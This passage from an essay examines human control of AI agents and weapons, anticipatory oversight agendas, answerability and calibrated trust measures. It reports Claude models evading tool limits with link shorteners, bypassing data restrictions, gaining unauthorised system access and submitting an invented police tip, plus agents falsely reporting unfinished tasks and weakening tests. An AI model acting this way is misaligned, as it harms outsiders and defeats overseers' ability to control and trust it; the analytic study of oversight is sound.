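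Wood's alternative uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control is meaningful if people are in the policy loop. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle.

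A competent user can work around this weakness. She can choose short-range hardware, or set the weapon to deactivate after an hour. She can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. She can require all its sensors to agree before it fires, add a camera, and load a list of markings that prohibit an attack. Each step narrows the possible outcomes to ones closer to what she intended.

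Wood concludes that such a weapon extends its user's will. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one map square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do it, every strike on such a vehicle follows from that decision. The weapon may still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that a civilian might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not all of its effects. But Wood requires the user to know the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

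The disagreement is about whether a decision about a class of targets is also a decision about each member of the class. Wood thinks it is, as with anti-tank mines and long-range artillery. His opponent can reply that nobody judged that a particular driver should die, and that the same is true when a mine kills one. The comparison with older weapons therefore persuades only people who already accept those weapons.

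Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* supports Wood on the value of early decisions. It describes control as a series of judgments by developers, commanders and operators. It suggests that a commander's limits on area, targets and time can matter more than a last-minute intervention. But it also warns that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change. This is a bigger problem for Wood because he is willing to do without an operator who can end the engagement, while the article keeps one.

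### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood contrasts these will-extending systems with will-offloading ones, to which people hand over their own judgment. His main example is software that recommends targets to a military analyst. The analyst formally makes every choice, and the software cannot fire anything. But its recommendation comes first and frames the analyst's thinking, and an analyst who believes the machine judges better will tend to defer to it. In Wood's view, someone who only defers no longer has control, although careful design and training can prevent this.

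By this standard, a person in the loop can have less control than one who is off it. A programmer who approves every command without reading it has offloaded her will to the agent. She extends her will if she gives the agent a copy of the database, blocks its network access, limits it to two hours and lists the files it may change, even if she then leaves it to work unsupervised.

However, Wood expects people who deploy autonomous weapons to think through the targets, bystanders and limits in advance, while he expects people who receive recommendations to defer to them. The technology guarantees neither behavior. A hurried commander can reuse the settings from the last mission, or take them from the recommendation software that Wood distrusts. His distinction therefore describes ways of using a system better than kinds of system.

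Wood's test is also harder to apply to general-purpose agents. A weapon with a single grenade and a five-mile range can do only a few things, but an agent with a browser, a command line and a company's passwords can do far more than its user can foresee. By that test, the user does not control the agent until she has removed most of those options, which would also make it less useful. She could leave it more options if it reliably followed her reasons as well as her prohibitions.

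### The secretary agent's agenda

Baum and colleagues develop this possibility as anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the principal (the person who delegates the work) writes a *normative agenda* that states the conditions under which the agent may act for her. The agenda is meant to make the agent track her distal reasons, such as her commitment to her students, as well as her immediate request to clear the inbox. A human assistant would pick up many of these reasons from colleagues and from talking with her. An agent has no reliable way to do this, so she has to write them down.

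An agenda typically has four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, they might look like this:

- *Purposes* state what the agent should pursue and what comes first in a conflict. It should keep the calendar workable, and put student supervision ahead of press interviews.
- *Authorisation boundaries* state what it may and may not do. It may decline invitations from strangers, but it may not send unpublished work outside the group.
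- *Considerations* are the reasons it should weigh where no rule settles the matter. Students depend on her time, and collaborators have trusted her with their drafts.
- *Escalation triggers* state when it must hand control back. It should stop and ask if it is unsure who somebody is, if a request is new or the stakes are high, or if its refusals are falling mostly on one group.

The triggers are the main answer to the dilemma. They let the principal intervene in cases she has picked out in advance, so anticipatory oversight supplements intervention during the work. If the agent had needed to ask before sending the manuscript to a second person, she could have stopped its circulation early. But a trigger helps only if she has thought of the kind of case it covers, or if the agent recognises that a case is unfamiliar.

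Much of the agenda comes from her roles as a supervisor, a member of an institution with a confidentiality policy, and a recipient of a funder's money. These roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due. Baum and colleagues also use these roles to answer Veluwenkamp, who worried that we can't tell who is responsible when a system tracks reasons that everyone shares. The reasons in this agenda apply to her as the supervisor of these students, so they identify her in particular. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only when someone has such a role.

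A list of rules would not be enough, because no list could anticipate every exception. Suppose the agent may decline unsolicited media requests, but one comes from an old collaborator who is now writing as a journalist. The usual permission no longer holds. The proposed agenda would therefore preserve the reasons behind each rule, so that the agent can recognise when a rule no longer serves its purpose.

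Writing the agenda does not make the agent follow it. Training has to make the model responsive to such reasons, and technical limits have to hold even when the training fails. These limits can be inside the agent, such as a gate that blocks certain tools, or outside it, such as a sandbox or a monitor that halts the work.

### Inspection and revision

After the agent has worked for a while, the principal compares what it did with the agenda. She sees that most of the refusals went to students and realises that she held a priority she had never written down. She adds it, and the agent works under the revised agenda the next week. Inspection can also reveal cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked, and it gives students and collaborators a chance to object. Baum and colleagues call the process a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more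 precise.

This requires software whose records show how each action relates to the agenda and make patterns visible across many actions, while staying short enough for her to read. By the paper's standard, a system that produced a million correct justifications would be unacceptable if no human could get through them. Revisions also have to take effect quickly, without retraining the model each time. She also needs evidence besides the agent's own summary. In one study the paper cites, researchers attacked live agents to find their weaknesses, and some agents reported finishing tasks that the underlying system showed were unfinished.

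Inspection improves the next agenda only after people have been affected by mistakes in the last one. This may be acceptable if a student waits a week for a meeting, but less so if a collaborator loses credit for making a discovery first. The spiral therefore suits work in which early mistakes are small. As Baum and colleagues suggest, the principal should first test a draft agenda in simulation.

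### Four kinds of failure

The authors distinguish four ways in which this arrangement can break down. The examples below apply them to the secretary agent.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuited to the task | The principal never mentions that students come first | The principal |
| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | She explains why drafts are confidential, but the system stores only a ban on files with "confidential" in the name | The provider |
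| Compliance | The agent's behaviour departs from the agenda while it runs | The agent has the full rule and forwards the draft anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the agent's actions against the agenda | The log shows the refusals, but she never opens it | The principal, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Each kind of failure needs a different repair. A better agenda, for example, will not help if the system discards half of it. But the principal may struggle to tell a translation failure from a compliance failure, since in both cases she wrote a sound instruction and the agent did something else. To tell them apart, she would need to see what the agent received as well as what she wrote.

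Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current technology cannot support it, people should postpone using those agents. They read the record of deployed agents as a sign that the technology cannot yet support such oversight.

### Answering without being at fault

Harm sometimes occurs even when every part of the arrangement works. For example, a confidential draft might leak through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before, although the agenda was adequate and the principal inspected the records. This looks like a responsibility gap, because nobody was at fault or could have foreseen the leak.

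Baum and colleagues fill this gap with *strict moral answerability*, an idea Kiener developed earlier. Someone who is answerable owes somebody an explanation in terms of reasons, but does not necessarily deserve blame. The principal might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or she might offer an excuse by conceding that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known. She deserves blame only if she can do neither.

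The obligation is owed to particular people, in this case the collaborator whose draft leaked. They keep their right to an explanation even when the agent's workings are too obscure to reconstruct. The obligation is *strict*, as some legal offences are, because it holds whether or not the person who owes the explanation did anything wrong.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If the principal could not foresee the leak, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that although the principal had no chance to respond at the moment of the leak, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against them.

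Kiener's reply is plausible for familiar types of harm, but less so as the type becomes broader. If the description is vague enough, almost any harm belongs to a type that a careful person might guard against. Baum and colleagues limit this by asking which harms a person's role obliged her to prevent, so the account depends on roles being reasonably clear.

They think this creates more responsibility than anyone expected. The principal and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one's responsibility does not reduce the other's. This doesn't settle who should pay compensation, nor does it establish control, since a person can owe an explanation for events she had no power to change. Control requires the agent to change its behaviour when the agenda changes.

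### Luck and the appearance of control

Two principals might write the same agenda with the same care, but only one of them later meets an unusual case that the agenda doesn't cover. It seems unfair to call that principal's agenda inadequate because of bad luck.

Baum and colleagues accept that their view moves moral luck without removing it. The principal no longer depends on whether the agent happened to act well, but on whether her agenda happened to anticipate the situations that arose. They reply that her answerability does not depend on this luck. Luck can affect whether her answer is a justification or an excuse, and an honest failure to anticipate something may be an excuse. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. This seems right as long as the people who demand the answer remember that she did not know, as they do, how events would turn out.

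The worry about illusory control is more serious. An agenda, a log and a schedule of reviews look like control whether or not anyone is exercising it, and an organisation can produce all of them just to satisfy an auditor. The paper concedes that its account doesn't prevent this illusion, but argues that it makes a sham recognisable. A real agenda contains reasons as well as rules, a real inspection looks for patterns instead of only filing records, and the principal remains answerable however much paperwork she has.

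An organisation could check more directly by applying the tracking condition. It could change one consideration in the agenda, send the agent invented requests that the change should affect, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. It could also plant a harmless violation in the log and see whether anyone reports it. A sham arrangement would probably fail one of these tests.

The arrangement also takes time, because the principal has to read records regularly and keep the agenda up to date. Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if her employer gives her no support, however good the software is.

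### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

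On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted an invented witness account through the page's Philadelphia police form. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

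The clearest failure is in the specification. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general, which left an obvious gap. The model also chose its own tasks on pages that nobody had picked, so nobody had settled the purposes of the work in any detail. The test would fail Wood's standard too, since its designers could hardly foresee what the model would do on a random page.

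There was arguably a compliance failure as well. A false statement about a murder could count as destructive, and Anthropic itself says Claude should not have submitted the form. If the agenda includes ordinary unwritten norms, such as not inventing testimony, as Baum and colleagues' discussion of roles suggests, then the model violated it. The link-shortening cases are clearer compliance failures, because the model worked around a limit in the tool.

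The published details of the tip do not point to a translation failure, but some more serious incidents do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, and the models' instructions described a simulation without it, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

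Inspection of the police tip came too late. The record existed for ten weeks before anyone recognised what it contained, partly because there were so many records. In its investigation of the security incidents, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that mattered. It then scanned roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. No team of people could read that many, so the inspection depends on a model that somebody has to check. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the company looked for severe incidents first and milder ones afterwards. That order is sensible, but it left cases like the tip until later.

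A person approving each action would probably have stopped the tip if she had read it. An escalation trigger for any message to a real organisation would have done the same without interrupting the model's other work. Faster inspection alone would not have been enough, because a detective might have acted on the tip the same night. The case therefore favours anticipatory oversight over constant watching, but only if the triggers cover actions that reach outsiders and cannot be undone. Anthropic responded more broadly, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

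Luck limited the damage, because the tip's notification email went to spam and the police did not pass the tip on for investigation. On the strict view, Anthropic still owed the police an explanation. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Whether the principal or the provider was at fault matters little here, because Anthropic was both. But Baum and colleagues' account covers only a principal who is a single person, and a company can publish an explanation even if none of its employees understood the test, the instructions and the logs together. Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, outsiders can judge Anthropic's explanation of this one tip but not how often the same controls fail.

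## What is calibrated trust, and what does a team gain from it?

Someone who sets an agent's limits in advance, or decides how often to read its log, has to judge how far to trust it. If she trusts it too much, she will set loose limits and inspect its work too rarely, and if she trusts it too little, she will waste time checking work that was fine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do, which avoids both mistakes. But a person can have the right level of trust on average and still trust the agent in the wrong cases, so Lee and See distinguish calibration from two further properties, resolution and specificity.

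### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See illustrate calibration with a graph of a person's trust in automation (vertical axis) against the automation's capability (horizontal axis). Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust), which can lead to disuse.

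Resolution describes how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a coding agent fixes 90 percent of routine bugs but only 30 percent of bugs in the payment module, and the programmer expects it to succeed about 60 percent of the time at either. Her trust has poor resolution because it barely changes between tasks on which the agent's capability differs widely. If the two kinds of bug are equally common, her expectation is right on average, but she overtrusts the agent in the payment module, where mistakes do the most damage, and undertrusts it on routine bugs.

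Specificity describes how closely trust matches particular functions and moments. With high functional specificity, a person trusts the system's functions or modes to different degrees, while low functional specificity means having one opinion of the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment and from one situation to another. For example, the programmer would become more careful on the day her company moves to a payment library that the agent handles badly. With low temporal specificity, she would go on trusting the agent according to its record over the past year.

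People can have all of these properties without being suspicious. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. Similarly, research on trust between people has found that those inclined to trust others were better at predicting who deserved it. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily, though this needs more study. A general warning to trust the agent less would lower the programmer's expectations for both kinds of bug without teaching her which kind to worry about.

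### Performance, process and purpose

A person needs information about an agent to adjust their trust in it. Lee and See sort this information into three types. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it has achieved the person's goals so far. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. These types correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other.

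The programmer has evidence of the agent's performance because it has fixed her last twenty bugs. She learns about its process by seeing that it reproduces a fault before changing any code. Its purpose is to write and edit software, so she has less reason to trust it to decide which customers deserve a refund.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. They take a good record as a sign of a sound method, and a sound method as a sign that the designers had the user's interests in mind. These inferences are often reasonable, but they fail when an agent weakens tests to pass them. Its visible performance is perfect, so the programmer may wrongly assume that it works carefully. If she read its edits to the test files, she would find out, and her trust would probably fall sharply. Lee and See describe trust as fragile when it depends on a single basis and more stable when it depends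 on several.

But trust can be stable without being accurate. In the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff's study of workers adapting to computerised plants, trust began with trial and error, moved on to understanding how the technology worked, and ended in faith, which can survive evidence that should have reduced it. Understanding is also harder to reach with an AI agent than with a paper-mill controller, because the programmer can read the agent's commands but not how the model arrived at them.

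### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so many of them study whether people rely on a system in the right cases. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have a person answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Without the first answer, researchers could not tell whether a person whose final answer was correct had judged the advice well or had already reached that answer alone.

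Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the initial answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct. They calculate two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often a person who was wrong switches to correct advice. It divides the number of such switches by the number of cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was correct.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often a person who was right resists incorrect advice. It divides the number of times the person resisted and stayed right by the number of cases in which the person was right and the advice was incorrect.

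Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both has judged every disagreement correctly. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree because, if the person's answer doesn't change, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used these ratios. Another ten used an older approach, which compares only the advice with the final answer, and two assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it, the older approach counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues don't count it at all. Two studies of identical behaviour could therefore report different amounts of overreliance.

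### A hundred decisions

Suppose the programmer and her agent each judge whether 100 proposed code changes are safe to release. Both are right about 58 of them. Only the programmer is right about 12, only the agent is right about 22, and both are wrong about 8. Alone, she would get 70 right and the agent would get 80. They disagree 34 times, and her final score depends on what she does then:

score = 58 + (22 × RAIR) + (12 × RSR)

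| What she does when they disagree | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Follows the agent in a random 65% of cases | 0.65 | 0.35 | 76.5 |
| Follows the agent in a random 80% of cases | 0.80 | 0.20 | 78 |
| Always follows the agent | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows the agent exactly when it is right | 1 | 1 | 92 |

Calibrated reliance takes more than matching average reliance to the agent's average accuracy. The agent is right 80 percent of the time, but a programmer who follows it 80 percent of the time scores 78, which is worse than if she always followed it. One problem is that the agent's overall accuracy includes the easy cases that both get right. When they disagree, the agent is right only 22 times out of 34, or about 65 percent. If she matches her reliance to that figure, her score falls further. A programmer with perfect discrimination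 also follows the agent in 65 percent of disagreements, but she picks the ones where it is right and gets about 15 more decisions correct.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying on a system too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell when it is right and when it is wrong. In this example, the programmer who follows the agent in a random 80 percent of disagreements scores 14 points below the best possible score. If she followed it equally often but chose the cases as well as possible, she would follow it all 22 times when it was right and about 5 times when it was wrong, for a score of about 87. By this division, she loses about 5 points by following the agent too often and about 9 by failing to tell the cases apart. But if she followed it less often without learning to tell them apart, her score would fall.

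She can learn this only if the agent's errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic ones, which a person may learn to recognise. If all the agent's errors were random, she should always follow it, because it is more accurate than she is. If it regularly overlooks how changes affect refunds, she can trust her own judgement on those effects and follow the agent on everything else.

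### What the ratios show in practice

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 people recruited online, excluding one. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. For about half of the participants, the display also highlighted the words that most influenced the verdict. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them.

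Without the highlighting, people who were wrong switched to correct advice 29.6 percent of the time, and people who were right resisted incorrect advice 71.9 percent of the time. With it, the figures were 38.9 and 69.5 percent. The increase in switching was on the edge of statistical significance, and the small drop in resistance could easily be due to chance. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone, so their reliance was not appropriate by the paper's standard, which requires the team to outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

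Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice, but the 100 decisions suggest a less favourable interpretation. Anyone who follows advice at a fixed rate, without looking at it, will have two ratios that add up to 1, as they do in every row of the table except the last. People who stick to their own answers about 70 percent of the time would have ratios of roughly 30 and 70 percent. The ratios of the group without highlighting add up to 1.01, so its members may simply have been reluctant to change their minds. With highlighting, the sum is 1.08, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

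Someone who is only slightly able to tell the agent's correct advice from its incorrect advice can still beat the agent if their general tendency to accept or resist advice is right. In the programmer's case, someone who accepts 90 percent of the correct advice needs to resist only about 19 percent of the incorrect advice. Judging by the sum of their ratios, the people who saw the highlighting could tell the two apart about that well, but they leaned towards their own answers. With their ratios, the programmer would score about 75.

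*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same ratios to advice from language models and combines them into one score. It divides the rate at which people accept advice that would improve their answer by the rate at which they accept advice that would not. Someone who follows advice at random scores 1, and a higher score shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. But a programmer who accepts 2 percent of correct advice and 0.5 percent of incorrect advice scores 4, even though she has almost stopped using the agent and gets about 70 decisions right.

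Other combined scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect advice separately, they found no evidence that explanations had made people better at telling the two apart. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to follow advice, which raised the score because the advice was usually right.

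### Questionnaires and behaviour

These ratios measure reliance, but trust is an attitude, so researchers also ask people how much they trust the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though people who saw the highlighting accepted more correct advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI tended to follow its advice more, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their questionnaire answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

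A questionnaire can still be useful when its answers are only weakly linked to behaviour, since people can trust a system without using it and use it without trusting it. A more basic problem is that calibration compares trust with capability, and no answer on a seven-point scale corresponds to a system being right 80 percent of the time. A questionnaire can therefore show that one group trusts a system more than another does, but it cannot by itself show that either group trusts it too much.

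Behaviour is easier to compare with accuracy. Researchers count how often people agree with a system (the agreement fraction) and how often they change their answer after seeing its advice (the switch fraction). For numerical answers, they use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the system's. If a programmer expects a job to take 40 hours, the agent estimates 60, and she settles on 55, she has moved three quarters of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe how much people rely on a system but not whether they should. If the agent is nearly always right, a careful programmer and a careless one will have similar agreement fractions.

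Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most studies asked people to accept or reject AI advice on single decisions with a known right answer. Little of this resembles supervising an agent. A programmer might accept an agent's code, rewrite a third of it, and learn a month later whether it worked. She would not need the agent if she solved the problem herself first, so researchers usually lack the initial answer they need to calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

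Another behavioural measure is delegation, or how much of a job a person hands over. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game to measure it continuously. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt together with a robot called Otto, and can change Otto's share of the work at any time. The belt runs at a speed where each player can sort about 80 percent of the pieces alone. Otto makes no sorting errors but handles only 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pieces in time, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and players report how much they trust Otto and themselves.

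The design puts trust, reliance and capability on comparable numerical scales and tracks them over time, but it was a plan for a study, without results. Even with results, giving an 80 percent reliable robot 80 percent of the work would not necessarily mean that a player was well calibrated, because the best division also depends on how well the player does the rest.

### Measuring calibration by lost rewards

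Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid comparing trust with capability at all. They ask how much a team lost by following the wrong opinions. If each decision *t* earns a reward, the trust calibration distance is

T = Σ R(best opinion at *t*) − Σ r(opinion the team followed at *t*)

A team's distance from perfect calibration is the best total it could have earned minus the total it did earn. With one point for each correct decision, the programmer's distance is 20 if she always follows the agent and 22 if she follows it in a random 80 percent of disagreements.

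The measure gives more weight to serious mistakes. A researcher could deduct a thousand points for wrongly approving the deletion of a customer table and one point for approving a misnamed variable. The measure also works for teams of more than two and for opinions that are partly right.

However, the distance probably does depend on how well each member performs, although Henrique and Santos describe it as independent of this. A programmer who judges every disagreement correctly still has a distance of 8, because she and the agent get the same 8 decisions wrong. To reach 0, she would have to distrust answers that she and the agent had reached independently. The distance therefore reflects what nobody on the team knew as well as misplaced trust.

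Henrique and Santos also built an indicator that estimates which opinion is best before each decision. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the current circumstances and learns from the rewards it receives. They ran it on records from three earlier studies in which people received advice from an AI. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from 504 videos. Each correct diagnosis earned a point, and each wrong one lost a point. Alone, the doctors scored 5,229 of a possible 8,619 points. The AI scored 6,303, and the doctors scored 5,979 after seeing its advice. The best version of the indicator scored about 7,858.

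Henrique and Santos report improvements of 10 to 38 percent across the three datasets. These gains show that people had not used all the information in the records about whom to follow. No one saw the indicator while making a decision, so the results do not show whether it improved anyone's trust. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and some did worse than the original teams, so an organisation would have to find out in advance which one suited its work. The method also needs accurate rewards immediately, but a programmer may not discover that a change was unsafe until the end-of-year accounts fail to balance.

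### Why every session began in undertrust

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot designed to measure the gap between trust and capability while people work. It keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for the user's trust and one for the system's trustworthiness. The chatbot records overtrust when the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, and undertrust when it falls short by more than that threshold. The researchers tried it with 15 people on tasks in hiring, finance and law, recording 144 steps in all.

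Every session began in undertrust because the software compared a test score with a questionnaire score as though both used the same unit. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test of knowledge. The trust score came from a questionnaire and started between 0.54 and 0.75. With thresholds of 0.06 to 0.08 for the gap between the two scores, no participant could have begun as well calibrated. Participants were not especially wary, and on average they rated their willingness to trust at about 5 out of 7.

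One session shows how this distorts later readings. A participant on a legal task began with a trust score 0.27 below the system's score. Researchers then secretly put a flaw in a response and recorded it, which lowered the system's score to 0.73. The participant's score did not change, so the gap shrank to 0.07, just outside the range that counted as well calibrated. By this measure, calibration had improved because the chatbot had become worse. The researchers had also set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, where they thought the stakes were highest, but the software signalled a problem less often on those tasks than in hiring or finance.

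Ding and colleagues rightly conclude from this that the software should start from evidence about the task at hand, or leave the state of calibration undefined until enough evidence has accumulated. They also recommend that it keep the evidence behind each score, so that someone can see which side a gap came from. The problem goes back to Lee and See's graph, where the diagonal is meaningful only if the two axes share a scale. The graph can illustrate overtrust without a shared scale, but software needs one to report overtrust during a task.

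### Does the team beat its better member?

If people judged their disagreements with an AI well, the two together should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They call it *human augmentation* when the team beats the person alone and *synergy* when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They measured both with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

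Teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two members (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The same is true of the programmer who follows her agent in a random 80 percent of disagreements. She makes 78 correct decisions, more than the 70 she makes alone but fewer than the agent's 80. On average, an organisation that cared only about the outcomes these experiments measured would have done better to leave the task to whichever member was better at it. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it is more relevant to compare the team with people working alone.

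Results varied widely around this average, partly depending on the task. When people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than their better member alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams did slightly better than either member alone (g = 0.19), although this result by itself was compatible with no effect. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that people do well with routine parts that AI does well, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

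Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the team outperformed both members (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Both results appeared in one of the analysed studies, which used the same design for two tasks and an AI that was 73 percent accurate at each. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI.

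Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since it takes some knowledge of birds to notice that an AI has misidentified one. But the pattern could also arise if everyone judged disagreements equally well and preferred their own answers. Suppose the programmer accepts 40 percent of correct advice and rejects 80 percent of incorrect advice. With the original 100 decisions, she scores about 76, below the agent's 80. If she and the agent swap abilities, so that she alone is right 22 times and the agent alone 12 times, the same habits give her slightly more than 80, and the team beats both members. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the reliance ratios from each experiment as well as the final scores.

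In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy. The analysis provides little evidence about agents that carry out long tasks themselves, because it covers mostly older systems, such as classifiers that recommended one of a few answers. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

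Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. As of October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Overall, as before, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than their better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). More capable and versatile systems had not produced synergy on average.

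The finding about synergy is weaker than the size of the project suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone. The authors themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent also did an audit, but the authors acknowledge that different models may make similar errors. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably under-represents the newest models.

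If AI systems keep improving faster than the people who work with them, calibration will add less. In the 100 decisions, perfect discrimination improves on the agent's score by 12, because the programmer alone is right in 12 cases. With a better agent, there might be only 2 such cases. Those 2 could still justify her involvement if the agent's errors in them would have deleted customer records, but a count of correct answers would not show this. Some researchers therefore think a team should aim for something other than calibration.

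The 2026 analysis also found that teams did better when they divided the work, for instance by giving the person and the AI different subtasks. This held whether teams were compared with the person alone or with the better member. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show an effect. The newer result is still a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

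There is still reason to expect such a benefit, because a team that knows what its agent is good at can divide the work accordingly. Suppose the programmer can fix 70 percent of bugs of either kind, while her agent fixes 90 percent of routine bugs and 30 percent of those in the payment module. If there are 50 of each, she would fix 70 alone and the agent would fix 60 alone. If she takes the payment module and leaves the routine bugs to the agent, they fix 80 between them. To divide the work this way, she needs to know what the agent is good at, but she doesn't have to decide whether to believe each answer.

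## Why does trust outrun an agent's reliability?

To divide the work well, the programmer has to know what her agent can do, and she mostly learns this by watching it. When failures are rare, watching misleads her, because most people who use the agent for a few days never see it fail.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent does something destructive once in every 500 actions on average, and the failures are independent. The chance that 100 actions in a row go well is

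(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

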